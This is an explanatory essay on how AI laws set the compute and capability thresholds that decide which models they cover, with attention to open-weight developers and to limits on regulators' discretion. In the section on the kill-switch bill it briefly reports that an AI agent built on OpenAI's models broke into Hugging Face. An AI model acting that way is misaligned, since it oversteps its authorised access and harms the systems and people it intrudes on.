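# Statutory limits on discretion over AI capability thresholds

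## Which models an AI law covers, and what open-weight developers fear

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence place their strictest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents or hiring an outside auditor, on the developers of a small group of very powerful models. The laws use a threshold to define that group. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted thresholds since 2024, and all four rely mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model.

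AI changes fast enough that any capability threshold will eventually be in the wrong place, so a statute has to settle who may move it. A regulator's discretion is the range of threshold decisions it can lawfully make without new legislation. Companies and research groups that publish their models for anyone to download tend to want that discretion narrow, because they fear that a regulator will one day tighten the threshold, moving it to cover more models, until it covers theirs. Safety advocates fear that a threshold that never moves will miss dangers nobody had in mind when the legislature voted. Legislatures can choose from many designs between a fixed threshold and an agency with full discretion, and these differ in whom they reassure and how well they keep up with changes in AI.

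### What the laws measure

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, computers repeatedly run text through the model, compare its predicted next word with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of multiplications and additions this takes, which laws state in floating-point operations (FLOP). The American laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

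Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold like this one. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the useful speed of each chip, times the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 operations. A run of that size has to be planned, so a developer won't reach that total by accident. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a survey of the drafting options, also describes compute as easy to measure and verify, which helps regulators as well as developers.

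Compute thresholds in law are an indirect measure of danger. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model may be more dangerous. According to the survey, definitions based on compute tend to drift from their purpose. When better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

The alternative is a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used both kinds of threshold. Its broad definition covered models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons. For reporting, it set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the Department of Commerce wrote something more detailed.

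A capability threshold does not become outdated when algorithms improve, but it has two other problems that matter a good deal to people who publish models. First, developers generally cannot measure a capability until they have already paid to train the model. Second, benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, capture the abilities of general-purpose models poorly, so somebody has to judge whether a given model's performance is high enough to count. A regulator may therefore exercise discretion every time it classifies a model, whereas under a compute threshold discretion lies mostly in changing the number.

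The 10^26 figure had a rationale when the executive order adopted it. According to the same survey, the most capable models of the day had taken 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have gone clearly beyond what was known. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the figure. She reports that the first model to pass it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, sixteen months after the order. She also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

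### Why nobody can recall a published model

Most of the best-known AI products run on the developer's own computers. Users get answers from the model, but the developer keeps the weights. If a problem turns up, the developer can filter requests, patch the model, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download, run on their own or rented machines, and modify by further training. The developer cannot shut off downloaded copies, and deleting the original leaves them in place. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that people had downloaded Meta's open model more than a million times, and that companies have little or no control over what happens after a download.

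Both fears arise because developers cannot recall weights once they are published. If a legislature extends its law to models already released, a developer who sells access can comply by changing the service, but one who published the weights cannot comply with any duty that requires control over the copies, such as monitoring use, adding a safeguard or shutting the model down. From a safety perspective, a threshold has to cover an open-weight model before release, because a dangerous capability discovered a month later cannot be withdrawn, and covering the model only then is of little use.

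Marginal risk is the danger a released model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes part of this idea. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A textbook counts as such a source but another foundation model does not, so a developer could not excuse a release by pointing to a rival model that gives the same help.

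### Five choices in every threshold

A legislature that sets a threshold makes five separate choices: what to measure, what value triggers duties, who may change the measure or the value, what procedure they must follow, and what they must show to justify a change.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. Only the legislature may change the threshold, after yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, and it needs no particular proof to do so. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25, and the European Commission may amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Commission's *Article 51* ties amendments to technological developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

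Keeping these choices separate matters because a statute can be strict on one and loose on another, and people on opposite sides of the argument often have different ones in mind. For example, a developer may accept a threshold of 10^26 but object to who can change it, while an advocate may be content that an agency can lower the threshold but worry that it is based on the wrong measure.

"Evidentiary burden" here means the proof a regulator needs before it changes a capability threshold for everyone. Separate proof decides which side of an existing threshold a particular model falls on. European law lets a developer dispute how an individual model is classified even when the threshold stays the same.

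### The thresholds in December 2026

Legislatures have enacted four thresholds of this kind, but only two of the laws are in force. The New York definitions come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Illinois definitions come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A size floor is a minimum training cost or company revenue below which a law, or its stricter part, does not apply.

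| Law | Training compute | Size floor | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
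| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | Applies since 2 August 2025 |

The dates come from National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 51*.

The American revenue floor exempts smaller developers from only some requirements. A developer with revenue under $500 million (counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year) still falls under all three American laws if its model crosses the 10^26 threshold. In California it must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The floor exempts it from publishing a safety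 framework and summaries of risk assessments and, in Illinois from 2028, from undergoing a yearly independent audit.

People who only modify someone else's model seem to be outside the American definitions. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power of their own to pass the threshold. A student who spends a weekend fine-tuning a downloaded model uses far less.

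A federal threshold may follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that also starts at 10^26 operations and that Congress has not passed. For now, Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three state laws as a de facto national standard. This is almost literally true for open-weight developers, because a company that sells access can refuse customers in one state, but a file on the open internet will reach every state and the EU. Stricter rules in any one of these places therefore matter to an open-weight developer almost as much as stricter rules in all of them.

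### What open-weight developers said

Open-weight developers' objections are best documented for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to test for hazards, take precautions before release and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state's Attorney General sue them.

On 8 August 2024 Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, together with EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes open models, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They supported the bill's goals but thought it needed improvement "so that it does not harm the open-source community". Mozilla introduced the letter by describing itself as highly aligned with the aim of reducing AI risk. The bill was then changed, but Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024),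 issued as the bill went to the governor, still referred to "the serious harm this bill may do to the open source ecosystem".

The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* and argued in an open letter that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models. *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, addressed to the governor, says the bill "would stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment.

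The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* contains the objection most relevant to the threshold. The think tank and its allies, who are not model developers, conceded that the bill banned no existing open model but still called it "a gradual legislated phasing out". They also objected to using training cost as a test, because a company that crossed the threshold would be "regulated in perpetuity" while a competitor who trained a similar model six months later, with cheaper computing, might escape regulation altogether. This complaint fits poorly with a fear that the rules will tighten, since a fixed dollar threshold loosens as computing gets cheaper. But it does show that developers can lose whether a threshold tightens or loosens over time.

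Business critics of the bill also complained of a shifting threshold, and the threshold did change while the bill was before the legislature. The supporters' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, ended up with two versions on one page. At the top, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Further down, it covered models above 10^26 "and other models with similar capabilities", which is much looser.

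According to the supporters' explainer, a developer could publish the weights of a covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked specific, highly hazardous capabilities, and people who built on a published model took on no new duties. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, only future legislation could change the $100 million floor, and the shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's own control. These are good answers to part of the worry, but the final text let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. The $100 million floor limited how far the agency could tighten the law's coverage, but a developer still could not know what the compute threshold would be in 2028.

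An early remark from the safety side helps to explain why such assurances often fail to reassure. A member of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that was working on a licensing proposal for frontier models, gave critics a personal opinion that the draft's threshold was "a work in progress" and would probably change significantly. The member had just dropped one criterion in response to criticism and promised to exempt open models that were already public. But the same person explained that the definition was wide on purpose. It set out which models the government would have authority over, and the government would then restrict only some of them, with a fast track for the clearly harmless. To an open-weight developer, this means that the statute would grant the authority and leave restraint to whoever held office.

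The newer laws impose lighter duties than SB 1047 would have, mostly to publish and report, so crossing the threshold has less serious consequences. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. If the duties stay light, a tighter threshold is only a nuisance. But legislatures may add duties, which would then apply to models already covered. Illinois adopted California's definitions almost word for word and added a yearly audit, and New York bars a large frontier developer from operating there unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs.

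The people who fear tighter rules are not the only ones who expect them. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies that SB 53's definitions "will likely expand over time". The California legislature made a similar point in its findings, saying that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that additional legislation may then be needed.

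### The fear of a frozen line

Export controls are the standard example of a technical threshold that went wrong. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations per second they could perform. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. After first covering too many computers, the threshold later covered too few, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". By then no new number would have fixed them, because the metric itself had stopped making sense.

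Both failures have close analogues in AI. By Maldonado's figures, a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. In the other direction, she lists several ways to get a highly capable model without a large training run, so two models with identical abilities can end up under different rules. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs and it picks up much of the large one's skill. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computation when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

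Advocates of wide definitions also argue that nobody can predict a model's exact capabilities before training it, so a definition that is sure to include the dangerous models has to include some harmless ones. The member of the Center for AI Policy made this argument explicitly. Supporters of SB 1047 made a similar argument about timing. They accepted that the models of 2024 lacked the extreme capabilities the bill targeted, but held that models from the next couple of years might have them.

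Legislators worry about slowness too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a December 2026 panel, the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a federal proposal that would stop states from legislating for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He was talking about preemption (federal law overriding state law), not thresholds, but a threshold that only a busy legislature can change may easily go unchanged for that long.

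Different evidence would confirm each of the two fears. It may take a disaster to show that the threshold should have been lowered, while the evidence that a regulator tightened it needlessly would be models that nobody published, which are hard to count.

### What would reassure, and what keeping up takes

An open-weight developer deciding whether to spend a year and a large sum on a model needs four things from the law.

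Developers need to be able to tell before training whether a law will cover their model. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to recitals (explanatory passages) in the AI Act where EU lawmakers reasoned that developers plan their computing in advance and so should know before a model is finished that it will cross the threshold. California's Department of Technology must consider, each time it recommends an update, how well a person can tell before training or release whether the law will apply. A compute threshold makes coverage easy to predict, provided the number does not change between the start of training and release, while a capability threshold almost inherently makes it hard.

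A developer can live with some uncertainty about where the coverage threshold will be in three years if the statute limits how low it can go. Without that limit, a careful developer would assume it could fall to any level. A fixed floor provides the limit even when everything else can change. Under SB 1047, for example, no agency change to the threshold for computing operations could have extended coverage to a model that cost less than $100 million to train.

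An AI law must not impose duties retroactively, because a developer cannot control copies of a model that other people hold. None of the American definitions has a cut-off date. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, regardless of when that happened. If the legislature lowered the threshold, models published years earlier would become frontier models unless the amendment exempted them. This would be tolerable for a duty such as incident reporting, since a developer can report what it learns, but a duty to monitor use or shut the model down would be impossible to meet.

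Finally, a developer needs a way to contest its model's classification. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer may rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. This option is narrow, though. Pinsent Masons notes that the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it has, and must argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The American definitions depend only on the number of operations, so a developer can dispute only that number.

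To keep up with AI development, a procedure for changing thresholds must be fast and able to cover new kinds of risk. The first model above the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations appeared sixteen months after the order, so a procedure that takes two or three years to change a number will usually be adjusting to the previous generation of models. Speed doesn't help with new kinds of risk if the law allows changes only to the threshold's value. Even if the Commerce Department had been able to double its supercomputer threshold overnight, it would still have been counting theoretical operations per second.

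A regulator can change thresholds quickly and still let developers know in advance which models are covered, if each change applies only to training runs that start afterwards. It is harder for a legislature to promise that models below some limit will never be covered and still let the regulator act on new dangers, because a new kind of danger may well appear in a model below that limit.

### Four test cases

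We can compare the designs by applying each one to the same four situations. In all four, the developer earns enough to clear any revenue floor, except where the floor itself is the issue.

An efficient open-weight model might take 2 × 10^25 operations to train and match the dangerous skill of an older model that took 2 × 10^26, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Better algorithms or distillation could account for the tenfold saving. The older model would be above the American threshold of 10^26, but the new one would be well below it. The EU's presumption would still cover the new model because its threshold is 10^25. A well-designed law would cover the new model before its developer publishes the weights.

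The ordinary model is an open-weight model from 2029 that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and adds no danger beyond what existing tools and information already pose. Epoch projects that many other models will also be above the compute threshold by then. Every threshold in the table covers the ordinary model. A good design exempts it, or at least keeps the burden of being covered low, and the developer knows this before training starts.

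A threshold can miss a danger because it measures the wrong thing, in which case its value hardly matters. Suppose an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations becomes dangerous in a way the statute's measure does not register. Under a compute threshold, the danger might come from very heavy computation when the model is used. Under a capability threshold that lists weapons and cyberattacks, it might come from a skill at manipulating people, which the drafters left off the list. The question for each design is whether anyone has the power to respond and how long that takes.

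The hostile regulator is an administration that wants to lower the threshold to hurt a developer it dislikes. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the developer's best open-weight model took 6 × 10^25, and the administration wants to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 so that the law covers that model. It has no evidence of danger, but its lawyers will describe the change as a response to new risks. Its proposal will look much like that of an honest regulator trying to cover the efficient model, which requires an even lower threshold. A statute that lets the honest regulator act quickly and on thin evidence gives the hostile one the same power, unless it requires the two to prove different things or follow different steps.

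## Numbers written into the statute

A legislature can stop a hostile regulator from moving a threshold by writing the number into the statute and keeping for itself the power to amend it. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is fixed in this way.

A statute can also set a number as a starting value, which a clause elsewhere lets an agency replace. SB 1047 combined a fixed number and a starting value in one definition. The definition covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, a figure only the legislature could change, and that used more than 10^26 operations, a figure a state agency could change from 2027. The two kinds of number look the same in the text, so a developer who wants to know whether an agency can change a threshold has to look for the clause that grants the power.

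### Why an agency cannot rewrite a fixed number

The leading American case is about air pollution. The Clean Air Act requires certain facilities to get a permit if they emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those limits made sense for the pollutants Congress had in mind, but they are very low for carbon dioxide. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to count greenhouse gases, they would have covered thousands more sources, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, including small ones that Congress never intended to regulate. The EPA tried to fix this with a "tailoring" rule, which replaced the statutory limits with 100,000 tons a year for greenhouse gases.

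The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) held that the EPA had no authority to do this. The court reasoned that an agency's job is to carry out a law, not to "revise clear statutory terms that turn out not to work in practice." According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the EPA could not require a permit from a facility solely because of its greenhouse gas emissions, whether the threshold was 100 tons or 100,000.

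This strongly protects open-weight developers. If a statute sets the threshold at 10^26 and grants nobody the power to change it, an agency that announced 5 × 10^25 would very probably lose in court, however good its reasons. The case concerned a federal agency, so it does not bind state courts, but a state agency that replaced a clear statutory figure would face the same objection. The rule can also hurt developers. The EPA was trying to loosen its threshold to spare small facilities that an outdated number had caught. An agency that wanted to spare harmless open-weight models in 2030 would have no more power to raise 10^26 than to lower it.

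A fixed threshold also leaves open what covered developers must do. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's amended RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, including the power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could add to the duties of a developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train without another vote in the legislature, but it could not do so for a developer at 9 × 10^25.

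A training-compute threshold also leaves open what goes into the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list several unanswered questions in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Developers now train models partly on text that other models generate, and it is unclear whether the computation that produced the text counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so some operations happen twice. If a model one day keeps learning while people use it, all of its use might count as training. Each question has several reasonable answers, and two states with the same 10^26 threshold in their statutes could settle on different ones. Whoever enforces the law therefore has some discretion, even if nobody can change the number.

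### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

SB 1047 used the term "covered model" for any model above its threshold. The bill went through several definitions of the term in 2024, which show that a statute's coverage depends heavily on how it combines its numbers.

The March text, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained that way. The version the Senate passed in May tied the comparison to a year, covering a model trained with enough computation to match or exceed one trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

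According to a footnote in the committee's analysis, those two words were left over from earlier drafting and the bill's author had agreed to remove them, but they were still in the May text. They fix the comparison at the skill level of 2024, so the law covers smaller models as algorithms improve. Without them, the comparison would be with whatever 10^26 operations can produce at the time, which rises as algorithms improve, and the clause would cover only models that were unusually efficient for their day.

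In June the Assembly changed the definition to require that a model exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million, and the final version kept this structure. The developer would reasonably estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Market prices make the estimate harder to manipulate, since a company that owns its chips cannot claim that its computing was nearly free.

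At first the change made almost no difference to which models the bill covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the cost of a 10^26 run in 2024 above $100 million, in which case the floor exempted nobody. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, thought in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the floor would start to matter within the year. He cited rough estimates by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of $70 million or $110 million, depending on the chips. Either way, the two versions of the bill would have covered increasingly different sets of models from then on.

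Suppose, for example, that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in mid-2024 and that the price of computing halves every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. Suppose also that the computation developers need to reach a given level of skill halves every 16 months, the rate that Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives for past progress in algorithms. The compute figure stays at 10^26 throughout.

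| Middle of | Smallest model covered, May version | Smallest model covered, final version | What a 2024 developer would need to match the model in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |

The May version joins its two tests with "or", so a model needs to meet only the easier one. The compute needed to meet the skill test halves three times in four years, falling from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The final version uses "and", so a model must also meet the harder test. After the price of compute halves twice, $100 million buys 4 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with fewer costs too little to be covered. By 2028 the two thresholds differ by a factor of 32, although nobody has amended either.

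The last column shows how far the final version would have loosened. A model that just escaped coverage in 2028 would be about as capable as one that needed 32 times the original compute threshold in 2024. The assumptions are rough, and slower progress would narrow the gap, but as long as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, the May version automatically tightens and the final version loosens.

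thezvi called the change "The Big Flip" and regretted it, though he also thought it might do little practical harm. The largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. A model that somebody could train for $100 million in 2026 would be behind models that others had already built.

The May version let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" for a covered model if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. thezvi considered this an excellent way to deal with harmless models, but it was less comfortable for small developers. Under the March text, a developer had to certify the equivalent determination to a state agency under penalty of perjury, so it would have borne the legal risk of being wrong about what its own model could do. Committee amendments, set out in the Assembly Committee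 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), removed the exemption in June. With the dollar floor in place, a developer could stay outside the law on the basis of a cost calculation, without vouching for the model's behaviour.

### The line for fine-tuned models

SB 1047 also had to settle who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. This matters mainly for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. According to thezvi, an early draft could have made developers who released weights fully liable for unrelated models that others later built on them.

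The June amendments first dealt with this with a proportion. If someone modified a model using more than 25 percent of its original training compute, the result counted as a new model, and the original developer was no longer responsible for it. The threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a 10^26 model and 2.5 × 10^26 for a 10^27 model. Applying the rule required knowing how much compute the original had taken, so a developer who let others fine-tune a model had to give them enough information to work that out.

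Under the final text of SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations as a developer. The agency could later change the number of operations but not the dollar amount.

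At the 2024 price in the example above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the compute threshold determined who was covered. Once prices had fallen by two-thirds, after a little over three years, the $10 million threshold would determine coverage instead. As prices kept falling, a modifier could use more and more computation without becoming a developer under the bill. The fixed dollar amount would therefore slightly disadvantage the original developer, who would remain responsible for more heavily altered copies.

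### Opposition after the amendments, and the veto

The narrower definition did not end open-weight developers' opposition. The joint letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face came about two months after the $100 million floor went into the bill, and Mozilla was still objecting when the bill reached the governor.

This may seem odd, because a non-profit such as EleutherAI was unlikely to spend $100 million on one training run. The explanation is probably that small open-weight groups depend on models they did not train. They fine-tune, study and distribute weights from companies such as Meta, which were always going to be above the floor. If Meta stopped publishing its weights, these groups would lose access to new ones even though the floor exempted them. The bill's liability and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk still applied to the large developers.

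Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Most open-weight critics had complained that the bill covered too much, but Newsom's argument, taken on its own, is a reason to cover more small models.

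He did not hold to it strictly. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on size, through a compute threshold and a revenue floor. He probably accepted SB 53 more because its duties were much lighter than because he had changed his mind about size.

### Covering companies instead of models

A size floor adds a second condition to a model threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose replacing the model threshold with one based on company size. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would be responsible for all its risky activities, whichever model is involved, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets and vets its staff.

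Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds is o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI released both models in September 2024. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A company threshold would have covered it, since OpenAI would have been a covered company anyway. They also expect companies to change more slowly than models, so a legislature could follow the changes more easily and would have to update the number less often.

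Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might split its research spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that few firms can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so a bad-faith attempt would be easy to spot. A second objection is that dangerous abilities may spread. If models well behind the frontier could one day help people build biological weapons, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to how such models should be regulated.

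This objection is close to decisive for open-weight releases. A developer with a budget of $50 million can publish a file as easy to copy as Meta's. The case for regulating companies rests partly on the idea that risk comes from a company's continuing activities, as when a bank's failure makes its products unsafe overnight. But an open-weight model no longer depends on what its developer does after publication.

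Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses a similar test. Reason Foundation reports that the bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A legislature that writes a dollar threshold into a statute needs to know whether it will loosen or tighten over time. Michigan's $100 million test per company tightens because AI companies spend more each year, whereas SB 1047's $100 million floor per model loosens because the same model gets cheaper.

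### H.R. 9917, where the numbers are only a start

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, uses both kinds of dollar test. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November.

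The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar means and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This revenue test is narrower than California's, which counts everything that a developer and its affiliates earn. A company that makes its money from advertising and gives its model away would easily exceed California's figure but might earn nothing that counts under H.R. 9917.

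The hosting condition also excludes developers who only publish weights. It could cover a cloud company that sells access to another developer's open-weight model, if that system alone earned the company $500 million a year. The shutdown duty would then fall on a business that can carry it out, at least for copies on its own machines.

Lieu has said that the bill as written does not affect open-weight models. However, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he did not rule out adding them to the bill's alert system later.

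The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security change its definitions without returning to Congress. The Secretary must update the definitions of the covered company and the covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, weighing factors including the burden on small businesses, national security, "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", and anything else the Secretary finds relevant. All the figures in the definitions, and probably the hosting condition, are therefore starting values. The Supreme Court's air-pollution ruling would not help a developer here, because the EPA lost for lack of a power that this bill expressly grants.

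### New York drops its cost floor and its distillation clause

New York enacted a more elaborate fixed definition but dropped it before it took effect. The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

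Hochul had signed the act on the condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would place broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's definition and revenue floor.

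Deleting the cost floor means the act will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. In the worked example, a 10^26 run costs about $50 million by 2026, so the amended act covers it, while the original would no longer have done so. Deleting the distillation clause has the opposite effect, because the act no longer covers the small, capable models that compute thresholds tend to miss. At the same prices, a distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, twice what the clause required.

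The clause, too, would have become outdated, because by 2030 that model would cost about $2.5 million and fall outside it. It would also have been especially hard on open-weight developers, because a team can distil a published frontier model without permission and may not think of itself as a frontier developer. Still, New York gave up the only part of any enacted American definition aimed directly at efficient models.

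### Which open-weight developers a revenue floor protects

A revenue floor protects developers with little income, such as non-profits, research groups and young companies. It is easy to check, and developers can usually see well in advance that their revenue is approaching $500 million. New York separately exempts accredited colleges that do academic research, but California does not.

It does nothing for large companies that publish weights, such as Meta and IBM, even if they earn no money from the models themselves. These companies can easily afford to comply, but they can also choose to keep their weights private. That choice affects the small developers who build on their models, and no floor accounts for those developers' interests.

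Both the American state laws and H.R. 9917 count affiliates' revenue, so an open-weight startup can cross the revenue floor overnight when a large company buys control of it. It can also cross more slowly as its own revenue grows. Because the floor is fixed while AI revenues grow, it will cover more companies each year.

The revenue floor tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance quite well, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's published models are, which is what matters for safety. Lieu's office mentions Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, as one of several that are quickly catching up with the best American models. People can do the same things with the weights whether or not a startup like this has earned $500 million. The American state laws keep some protection, because a developer below the floor still owes the lighter duties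 if it passes 10^26 operations. A law that applied the floor to all its duties would lose that protection.

### How fixed numbers age

Every year, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, and the models below it become more capable.

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. The American threshold is ten times higher, but on the Epoch projection that Maldonado cites, it would cover about as many models in 2027 as the European one did in 2025.

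These counts somewhat overstate the burden, because one company can account for many models. California's heavier duties fall on companies, and a company can apply one published safety framework to ten models. Each new model still needs its own transparency report.

The second trend is harder to count because nobody keeps a list of dangerous models below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to models like o1-mini, and to the growing share of training that happens after a model has learned to predict text. Developers once used about 1 percent of their training compute for this later stage, and industry observers now suggest 10 to 20 percent. California and New York count that computation too, so it can take a model past 10^26 even if the first training run did not.

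A legislature can correct both errors, but it may take a long time. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law, put banks with $50 billion or more in assets under stricter supervision. Congress waited until 2018 to raise the threshold to $250 billion. AI changes much faster than banking. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every 16 months, it halves six times in eight years, and a developer could then match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.6 × 10^24. Even the EU's threshold of 10^25 would be several times too high to cover the new model.

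A legislature can also act quickly. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, 80 days later. But she and the legislative leaders had already agreed on it as a condition of her signing the original act, and the replacement text came from existing California law. Amendments not negotiated in advance will usually take longer.

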